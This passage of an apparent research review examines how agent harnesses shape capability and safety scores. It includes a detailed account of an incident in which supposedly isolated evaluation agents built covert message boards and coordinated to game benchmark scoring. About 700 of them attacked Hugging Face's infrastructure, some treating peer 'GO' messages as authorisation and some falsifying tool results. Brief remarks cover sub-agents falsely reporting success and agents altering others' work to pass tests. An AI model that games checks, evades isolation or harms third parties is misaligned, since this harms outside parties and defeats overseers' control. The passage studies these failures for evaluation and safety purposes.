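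Codex and Claude Code still use ReAct's basic cycle. The biggest change is the number of features around it, including compaction, permission rules, caching and the ability to start other agents. Codex also comes with instructions written for particular models, so a customer who changes the model may also change part of the harness.

### Functions that move between harness and model

ReAct needed examples in the prompt to show the model how to alternate between thoughts and actions. Developers now train this behavior into the model's weights, so a harness can leave the examples out.

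Compaction, which shortens a conversation that has grown too long, has moved from the Codex harness to OpenAI's model service, though not necessarily into the model's weights. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, the harness asked the model to summarize the conversation, and the summary became the start of the new history. Codex now sends a conversation that gets too long to an OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. Bolin describes this item as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A builder could read the old summary and notice that a rule was missing, but can't do this with encrypted text.

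Planning may be undergoing a similar shift. Anthropic gives its agents task-list tools, but with some models Claude Code includes them only if the builder asks. One possible reason is that those models track long jobs well enough without a list.

OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents through a collaboration tool in the harness. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports rare cases during training in which agents without that tool found other ways to communicate. OpenAI believes this unintended behaviour generalised from the multi-agent training, though it doesn't describe an experiment that rules out other causes. If it is right, a developer can no longer prevent cooperation by removing the tool, because the model has learned to look for a substitute.

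Some functions work better outside the model, at least for now. Wiedmann and colleagues found that prompting an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it did so, whereas giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. Claude Code's dynamic workflows feature also moves some planning out of the model's step-by-step output and into code. The model writes a program that determines which agents to start and how to use their results, and ordinary software then runs it.

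The line between harness and model changes as new models are released. A model may be able to do without a harness what its predecessor couldn't, and a harness built to make up for a weakness may later duplicate something the model already does. This makes it harder to test the two separately, because the same tool can be essential to one model and redundant for the next.

### Several agents at once

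A harness can also run more than one agent. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* sorts the possibilities by who coordinates the work, whether the workers communicate and whether they edit the same files. The main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | What determines the next step | How information travels |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | The main agent's output, one step at a time | Each sub-agent returns a final answer to the main agent |
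| Agent team | A lead agent's plan and the members' own choices | Members send each other messages and may share a task list |
| Fixed pipeline | A program | The program passes results from one agent to another |
| Shared environment only | Each agent's separate task | Agents come across files or other traces that the others have left |

A sub-agent in Claude Code usually starts with its own instructions and the project's rules, but none of the main agent's conversation history. It may read 50 files and run 20 commands, but the main agent receives only its final answer. This keeps the main agent's prompt short. However, if the sub-agent falsely reports success, the main agent doesn't receive the evidence against it.

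Even the measured token use of a single run depends on where we draw the boundary. The basic usage figure in Anthropic's development kit covers only the main agent's loop, while a separate figure includes the sub-agents. If a main agent uses 100,000 tokens and starts five sub-agents that use 200,000 each, the basic figure is 100,000 and the full one is 1.1 million. Someone who compared this agent with a rival on the basic figure would underestimate this agent's token use by a factor of eleven.

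Fixed pipelines are more predictable because a program controls the order of the work. A company might use one to check 500 files for the same fault, with one agent per file and a second group of agents to verify the findings. Claude Code's workflow programs can't read the clock or draw random numbers, so a run that stops halfway can resume with the same sequence of agents. But the agents themselves are no less variable, and some may fail. Anthropic's sample program drops the empty results of failed agents, so with a failure rate of 1%, an audit of 500 files would miss five on average. The final summary might not mention the missed files unless the program counted the failures.

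Agents that share only an environment need no coordinator, and their makers may not think of them as a group. Two programmers might each start a coding agent in the same folder. If one agent renames a function, the other's tests begin to fail, and it may change the first agent's work to make them pass. Claude Code can prevent this by giving each session its own copy of the files. This works only if the copies are separate and the agents share no other environment.

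### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a short text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending them to work alone. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

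OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's.

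All the sandboxes could reach the same internal store of software packages, and agents found that they could leave messages there. OpenAI writes that contact between agents often began when one left a note as a form of memory and others came across it. A harness normally provides memory and messaging, but here the agents made their own from a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

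On July 8 an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 was stuck on an impossible task and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found its message board, and many of them had the same problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scoring software checked only the flag. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the software would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't improve any agent's score, grew out of this work and that its main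 purpose was to learn how the scoring worked.

The group developed a rough organisation. PHASEONE10841 passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task, PHASEONE[big], which handed out hundreds of assignments that other agents divided further. Of 30 agents that METR's team picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but this did not always work. In a message OpenAI quotes, one agent complained that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

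Nearly all the agents came from two models, about 95% from an internal research model that OpenAI had not meant to release and about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The group therefore didn't correspond to any single product, model or task, and no harness had a list of its members.

### What a test of one agent would have missed

One of these agents, tested alone in a sandbox, would have had no message board to join. The first step, leaving a message that other agents could find, might also have been too rare for testers to notice. If, hypothetically, one run in 10,000 left such a message, 100 test runs would probably produce none, while 30,000 would produce about three. OpenAI was running agents on that larger scale, and a single board attracted 1,200 of them.

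The tester would also have underestimated what the agents could do. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One agent could not have run some of the experiments even in principle, because finding out what happened after an agent submitted its answer required that agent to end its run and others to be there to receive the information. METR is cautious about how much the cooperation helped overall, since some of it may have been a distraction, and the agents had not found a general way past the scoring by July 13, the end of the period METR studied.

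Some behaviour makes sense only when the agents are viewed as a group. Agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks in experiments that gathered information for the others. Some acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little budget left or that the group, misunderstanding the scoring, believed could no longer pass. In a record of one agent's run, such an experiment could easily look like a crash or a blunder, and a benchmark would count it as an ordinary failure.

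Agents also treated each other's messages as permission. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted in its reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, commenting that "GO authorization" had arrived. A test of the first agent alone might have scored the pause as good behaviour.

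Individual refusals did not protect Hugging Face either. Some agents left after writing that the attack was unethical, and one objected to a plan to email the owner of a dataset under false pretences, but the others carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Even a much higher refusal rate might not have been enough, because any discovery that one agent posted was available to all of them.

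But many individual agents' records contained plain statements that the agent was attacking a third party outside its task. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident. The tests also lacked other protections that customers' products have. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

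People at OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem. A team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on June 27 led staff to agents communicating this way, but they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down the package store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had set up a new board there. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the original board or understand its significance.

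Investigating a group is much harder than investigating a single agent. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It had to leave much of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and these often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the team found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove confidential material. The team's rough numbers are probably reliable because it could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but its account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

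OpenAI's remedies apply to several layers. It locked away the weights of the internal model, began building stronger sandboxes and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they are tested with tools. It is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

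## How much of a capability score belongs to the harness

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). If a table listed the higher figure as the score of Opus 4.5 next to another model's score from the standard harness, readers might credit Opus 4.5 with an advantage that came from Claude Code.

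Some studies have found much larger gaps than this, and others have found almost none. How much of a score belongs to the harness depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compared, how often they repeated each run, and whether they wanted to rank models or whole agents.

### Comparing models and comparing agents

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the meaning of the four-point gap depends on the rest of the set-up. If both models ran in the same harness, with the same tools, time limit and grader, the result is evidence that the higher-scoring model is better in that harness. If each developer supplied its own harness, the result compares two agents, and the lower-scoring agent may contain the stronger model.

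| | Comparing models | Comparing complete agents |
|---|---|---|
| What may differ | The model | The model, prompts, memory, tool handling and anything else that belongs to the agent |
| What has to match | The harness, model service, tools, environment, grader and budget | The tasks, environment, grader, safety rules and resource limits |
| What the testers must declare | The exact harness, prompts, memory and retry rules that all the models shared | Which components and outside services belong to each agent, and the rules that applied to all of them |
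| What a higher score supports | This model did better in this harness | This agent did better under these rules |

Both kinds of report also need the versions of the benchmark and grader, the scoring rule and an estimate of uncertainty.

Testers can also keep a model or agent fixed and change its surroundings, for example by giving it live web search in one test and a frozen collection of pages in another. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a test of robustness. Changing the prompt can test how robust a model's score is, but in a test of complete agents the prompt is part of the agent, so changing it produces a different agent.

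It is hard to test two models under exactly the same conditions. Providers accept different formats for tool descriptions, so a harness may have to describe the same tool in two ways. If a content filter blocks a request, a tester who records only right and wrong answers will count it as the model's failure. A shared harness may also suit one family of models better than another, especially if the harness is a commercial product. If a tester runs another company's model in Claude Code, the score partly measures how well that model fits Anthropic's design.

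Harnesses and benchmarks also change over time. Zhu and colleagues recommend running a few models or agents under both the old and new versions. If they all gain about three points, the benchmark's maintainers can present the two versions as one linked series. If the models or agents change order, the versions need separate rankings.

### Harness swaps and reruns

In Claw-SWE-Bench, a comparison of coding agents cited in *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model, which moved them by 29.4. But a low score can mean that the harness was badly connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that one harness in Claw-SWE-Bench scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one.

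Other comparisons change the model as well as the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, another software repair test. The lowest score comes from Opus 4 and at least one of the higher ones from Opus 4.5, so the newer model may explain the difference.

Liu and Han also noticed that most of these studies ran each combination only once. They cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A 5-point gap between two harnesses that were each run once could therefore be due to chance.

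To separate the harness's effect from run-to-run variation, researchers ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools and automatic compaction. The third harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a terminal and never shortens the conversation. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness flipped 13% of outcomes between pass and fail in the median comparison, and rerunning the same harness also flipped 13%.

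No harness was best overall. Each came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh model. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). So for these models, most of the extra machinery in Claude Code made little difference to the pass rate.

The averages hide some larger differences, however. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks four of the models solved in each run:

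| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the other models by at least nine tasks whatever harness they used. But HY4-Preview did better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent and worse in OpenCode, in both runs with each harness. Statisticians call this dependence on the harness an interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, divides the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them and repeated runs.

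An interaction between model and harness can have a mundane cause. Qwen3.8-27B, another of the seven models, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. Many of its responses in OpenCode reached the maximum output length, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue.

Harnesses could still affect capability scores despite Liu and Han's results. Their method would detect a true difference of a dozen points about half the time with 45 tasks, and a difference of about 5 points four times in five with 445. They tested mostly software repair and used three mature harnesses, so a carelessly built harness or a different kind of work could produce larger gaps. Cost varied more than accuracy. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

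### Ranking reliability on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Few researchers can afford to run every model in every harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking by a research group at Princeton University, covers 54 models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, but most possible combinations are missing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates which conclusions such incomplete data can support. Its main analysis uses 29,923 task attempts from HAL, and it checks some results on 13 more benchmarks from the Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks. The paper counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

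Reliability here is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how well a ranking would hold up under other conditions of the same kind. For a ranking of models, those conditions are other tasks and harnesses, but for a ranking of model-harness pairs they are only other tasks, because the harness is part of what is being ranked.

The model-harness pairs had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark, while the models had a reliability of 0.148 to 0.841 in the same data. When a model does well because its harness happens to suit it, a customer buying that agent should count the fit as a real advantage, but a researcher comparing models in general should treat it as a distortion.

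For models, the formula is

*R* = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ / *n*ₜ + *V*ₘₕ / *n*ₕ + *V*ₑ / (*n*ₜ *n*ₕ))

- *V*ₘ is the variance in the models' general ability, which is what the researcher wants to measure.
- *V*ₘₜ is the variance that arises because different tasks suit different models, and *n*ₜ is the number of tasks.
- *V*ₘₕ is the variance that arises because different harnesses suit different models, and *n*ₕ is the number of harnesses.
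- *V*ₑ is everything left over, including chance.

The formula has no term for a harness that gives every model a higher score than other harnesses do but leaves the models' order unchanged.

Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, Hardy and colleagues measure the variances on a log-odds scale, where 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of success and 1 to a 73% chance. On this scale, chance contributes a fixed variance of π²/3 (about 3.29).

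Here is an example with invented numbers. Let *V*ₘ, *V*ₘₜ and *V*ₘₕ each be 1 and *V*ₑ be 3.29, and suppose a team can afford 200 trials per model. If it runs 100 tasks in each of 2 harnesses, the reliability is

*R* = 1 / (1 + 1/100 + 1/2 + 3.29/200) ≈ 0.66

If it runs 20 tasks in each of 10 harnesses, the reliability is

*R* = 1 / (1 + 1/20 + 1/10 + 3.29/200) ≈ 0.86

Both designs use 200 trials. The averages retain half of the model-harness variance with two harnesses and a tenth with ten. Even with unlimited tasks, the two-harness design could not exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67. In practice, the ten-harness design would take more work, because someone has to connect all ten harnesses to the benchmark properly.

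The same numbers also show why rankings of pairs look much more reliable. Suppose the harnesses differ in general quality with a variance of 1 and no harness is especially suited to particular tasks. The total variance among pairs is then 3, and 100 tasks rank them with a reliability of 3 / (3 + 4.29/100), or about 0.99.

Hardy and colleagues' estimates for the nine benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Models | Model-harness pairs | Reliability for pairs | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
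|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results from scientific papers | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Programming for research | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repair | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
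| USACO | Programming contests | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web searches and files | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Slow everyday web research | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Tasks on live websites | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Even an unlimited number of additional tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.10 on every benchmark.

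Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the models if both ran the same tasks. Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947). We can be fairly confident that harnesses agree more on CORE-Bench Hard than on Online-Mind2Web, but the intervals are too wide to tell how much more.

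The uncertainty comes from how little the model-harness combinations overlap. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on a single benchmark. On USACO, 13 models produced 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. From this we can hardly tell whether different harnesses suit different models on USACO, and the estimate of 0.375 must depend heavily on the statistical method's assumptions.

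Low reliability can also mean that the models are too similar to separate. Liu and Han's models solved between 10 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks, so the strongest one was easy to identify in any harness. When the models on a leaderboard are nearly equal, their ranking depends much more on the choice of harness, even if the harness effects are the same size.

When Hardy and colleagues combined all nine benchmarks, they could not tell whether models or harnesses differed more in general quality. The standard deviation was 0.78 for models and 0.79 for harnesses. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, a model or a harness one standard deviation above average would raise the success rate to about 69%. But the 95% interval for harnesses runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so harnesses could vary hardly at all or twice as much as models.

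There is an 84% probability that the harness had more effect than the model on which tasks an agent solved. This seems to conflict with Liu and Han's finding that switching harnesses changed no more outcomes than a rerun did. One likely reason for the difference is that HAL usually compares a general harness with one built for the benchmark, whereas Liu and Han compared three general coding harnesses.

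Using more kinds of benchmark improves a model ranking at lower cost than adding tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. Their adjusted ranking also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of the scores did, although three of those comparisons included only six or seven models.

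### Five settings on four scientific tasks

Hardy and colleagues had to use whatever combinations other people had run. Wiedmann and colleagues ran every combination of five settings themselves:

- **Information:** no help, the name of the right tool, instructions for loading it, or a full recipe for the task
- **Reasoning:** none, discarded after each step, or kept in the prompt
- **Checking:** four versions of the prompt, from no mention of checking to an order not to submit an answer without convincing evidence
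- **Time limit:** 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- **Model:** Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters

This gives 432 configurations, each run five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs in total. Only some of these settings belong to the harness (the user usually supplies the information, for example), so the experiment measures the whole set-up around a model.

In each task, the agent had access to several specialist models, which are networks trained for a single scientific purpose. In three tasks, it had to find the right specialist and operate it correctly to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images, recognise the DNA regions that control when genes are active, or predict how RNA molecules fold. The fourth task was a set of astronomy questions on which the specialist was worse than the agent's own model, so the agent should have ignored it.

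For the three tasks with a useful specialist, Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the bare model and the specialist the agent closed:

*G* = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

Here *S* is the agent's score, *B* is the model's score without a harness, and *R* is the specialist's score. On RNA folding, the model scored 0 without a harness, the specialist scored 0.735, and the agents averaged 0.628, which gives 0.85.

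The 42% of configurations in which some runs finished and others did not is an average over the tasks. The figure was 18% for the astronomy questions and 72% for RNA folding. Scores also varied a great deal among the runs that finished. After the researchers set aside runs that did little or no better than a trivial answer, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variation in scores and differences between reruns explained the other 54%. The reliability of an average over *n* runs is then

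*R*ₙ = 0.46*n* / (1 + 0.46(*n* − 1))

One run has a reliability of 0.46, and five runs have 0.81. That is why Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs per configuration.

They measured the effect of each setting as the difference in average score between its best and worst level, divided by the typical spread among reruns. The ranges below cover the three tasks that needed a specialist:

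| Setting | Qwen3.5 models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.45 to 1.93 | 0.52 to 1.68 |
| Model size | 0.17 to 1.25 | Not applicable |
| Reasoning | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Time limit | 0.14 to 0.26 | 1.59 to 1.88 |
| Instructions to check | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

With the Qwen models, information had the largest effect on every task, ahead of model size. This ranking depends on the levels tested. On the galaxy task, every finished run with a full recipe matched the specialist, while about nine in ten finished runs without help made no serious attempt. A wider range of models or a less complete recipe could have put model size first.

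On all three tasks, the time limit affected Claude Sonnet 5 the most. Sonnet 5 made less than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model and about a fifth as many errors, but closed slightly less of the gap on average (0.83 against 0.87). A researcher who had studied only the Qwen models might reasonably have set a five-minute limit to save money, and would then have underestimated Sonnet 5.

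With the smallest Qwen model, longer time limits allowed more runs to finish but lowered the average score, partly because weak runs that would have timed out under a short limit now counted towards the average. The decline disappeared among configurations with at least three finished runs under every limit. With the largest model, extra time improved both completion and scores.

Under the strictest instruction to check their work, agents compared their answers with reference data in 22% of runs, up from 19% with no instruction, and checked only the format in about three quarters. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two models a tool that scored the agent's current answer against the correct solution. The share of runs with a real comparison roughly tripled, partly because using the tool counted as a comparison. The average gap closed rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for the middle Qwen model and from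 0.87 to 0.89 for Step-3.7-Flash, a model from another developer, while the cost per run rose by 40% or more. A real product could only offer a weaker check, such as a test on examples with known answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

On the astronomy questions, the bare model scored 97% and the specialist 67%. Almost every agent used the specialist anyway, and the agents averaged 69%. On a set of medical exam questions, the bare model scored 94%, but every agent relied on a weak medical model, and the best run scored 49%. A tester who had only the agents' scores would have concluded that the model knew little medicine.

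### Estimating the most a model can do

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help with a cyberattack needs to estimate the best result that anyone could get from it, including someone with a better harness than the developer's own. If *S*(*m*, *h*) is the true score of model *m* in harness *h*, and *H* is the set of all harnesses that exist, this maximum is

*C*(*m*) = max *S*(*m*, *h*), over every *h* in *H*

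A test covers only a few of the harnesses in *H*, and people keep building new ones. A model that scores 40% in every harness on the day of its release may score 60% a year later in a new harness, with the same weights. The first result was correct, but it showed only that the model could do at least that well.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. According to Starace, this is why METR treats its published estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others, so some of its lower bounds may be further below the model's maximum than others. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites another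 METR result, in which differences in elicitation changed scores on some agent tasks much more than a new version of the model did.

This problem would shrink if better models needed less help from their harnesses, and some evidence from software engineering suggests they do. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the advantage of complex harnesses over mini-SWE-agent generally declined as models improved.

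Starace predicted the same for GAIA and recorded the prediction before comparing three harnesses and five models, but the prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate harnesses than the two smaller Claude models did. Its scores with its best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points, or by 14 if runs that hit a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the gap. These two studies leave the trend unclear, so a developer can't assume that a stronger model has less hidden ability.

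A reliable ranking doesn't solve the problem either, because reliability concerns a model's average over harnesses. Suppose one model scores 50% in each of three harnesses, and another scores 35%, 35% and 80%. Both average 50%, but the second model is much more worrying if the tasks are dangerous, since an attacker would use only the harness that gives 80%.

Testers who try many harnesses and report the highest score face the opposite risk, because that score may be partly due to luck. If ten harnesses each had a true success rate of 50% on 45 equally hard tasks, each measured score would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the highest of the ten would be about 61% on average. Testers can avoid most of this error by running the top-scoring harness again on new tasks.

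A score also stops being a lower bound on ability if the agent can obtain the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed internet access.

Harnesses also complicate fixed capability thresholds, such as "solves half of these tasks". A harness that raises every model's score by ten points leaves the ranking unchanged but can push a model over the threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine HAL benchmarks, and that the scores' reliability was close to zero on several. They conclude that these data can't support reliable absolute scores for models. This is a problem for any threshold based on a model's score, whichever unit a policy is meant to regulate.

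Wiedmann and colleagues' results suggest that testers should vary the information and the time limit as well as the harness. An expert who gives an agent a detailed recipe may get far more from it than a novice using the same product, so a test without a recipe is weak evidence of what the expert could do. Sonnet 5's results suggest that the longest time limit an attacker could afford also matters.

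Developers have begun to include elicitation in their safety policies, but it is hard to show that they have done enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks for elicitation to one policy that promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The developer had not shown that its methods were thorough enough, or compared them with the effort a real attacker might make. Even a convincing comparison would apply only to the harnesses available at the time, so the developer would need to repeat the test when a much better harness appeared.

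## Whether a safety result survives a change of wrapper

Developers run many safety tests on a bare model and mark each answer safe or unsafe, but customers usually use the model inside a harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests how much the scores change when the harness changes.

### The same questions in four configurations

Six models answered the same 2,617 questions in four configurations:

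- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it.
- ReAct: the model runs in a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a search function that covers only the prompt.
- Multi-agent with a critic: the model answers, a second copy with different instructions looks for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first may revise its answer once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Only the final call receives the original question again.

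The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias. A question might describe a young man and an old man in a phone shop and ask which is bad with technology. If the passage doesn't say, the right answer is "unknown". TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The third, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinions.

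Gringras registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The study collected 62,808 answers and kept 60,112 after exclusions. Most of the excluded answers were Gemini's on sycophancy, which were dropped because they came from an older Gemini model than intended.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point loss with map-reduce means one more unsafe answer for about every 14 questions. For ReAct and the critic, Gringras tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore, which is a stricter test than failing to find a difference. Both harnesses passed, with the whole 90% interval for the difference within 2 points of zero.

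Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested. With its results excluded, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

The averages hide large differences between models. The changes below are in percentage points, and Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
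| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Opus 4.6 beat Llama 4 by 18 points when both answered directly, but by only 2 points with map-reduce. A company that chose Opus for its safety score would lose most of that advantage if it used map-reduce.

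Map-reduce changed the average rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus's rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that models sometimes copied the user's opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for half the questions, and gave non-sycophantic answers to 19% of those and 46% of the rest. Llama 4 did it for a quarter. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so this explanation is tentative.

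The critic's small average effect also combines changes in opposite directions. TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points, while accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the critic's instructions matters more than the extra calls. Gringras built three harnesses that each made four calls and differed only in their instructions. Neutral wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, and models answered "unknown" more often even when the passage gave the answer. BBQ counts these overcautious answers as wrong, though whether they are unsafe is debatable.

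Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variation in the results and harness choice only 0.5%. The harness figure is small partly because it compares differences in average scores with the much larger variation among single answers. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, and about 74% were safe, so the variance of single answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four configurations' average scores have a variance of about 0.0009, which is roughly half a percent of that. A harness can therefore turn one answer in 14 from safe to unsafe and still explain almost none of the variation. The 0.5% also leaves out every case where a harness helps one model and hurts another. The benchmark figure is larger mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. Models answering directly gave safe answers to 91% of the bias questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions.

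### Answer options that got lost

Most of the loss under map-reduce came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA, where scores fell by 19.3 points, and BBQ, where they fell by about 8. Gringras recorded what each call received and found that the model usually dropped the answer options when it split the question. About half of the recorded questions had options, but only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions contained any. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude that map-reduce makes models behave worse in general.

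To see how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every call and ran 200 questions on five models. The share of the loss that this recovered is

(*O* − *M*) / (*D* − *M*)

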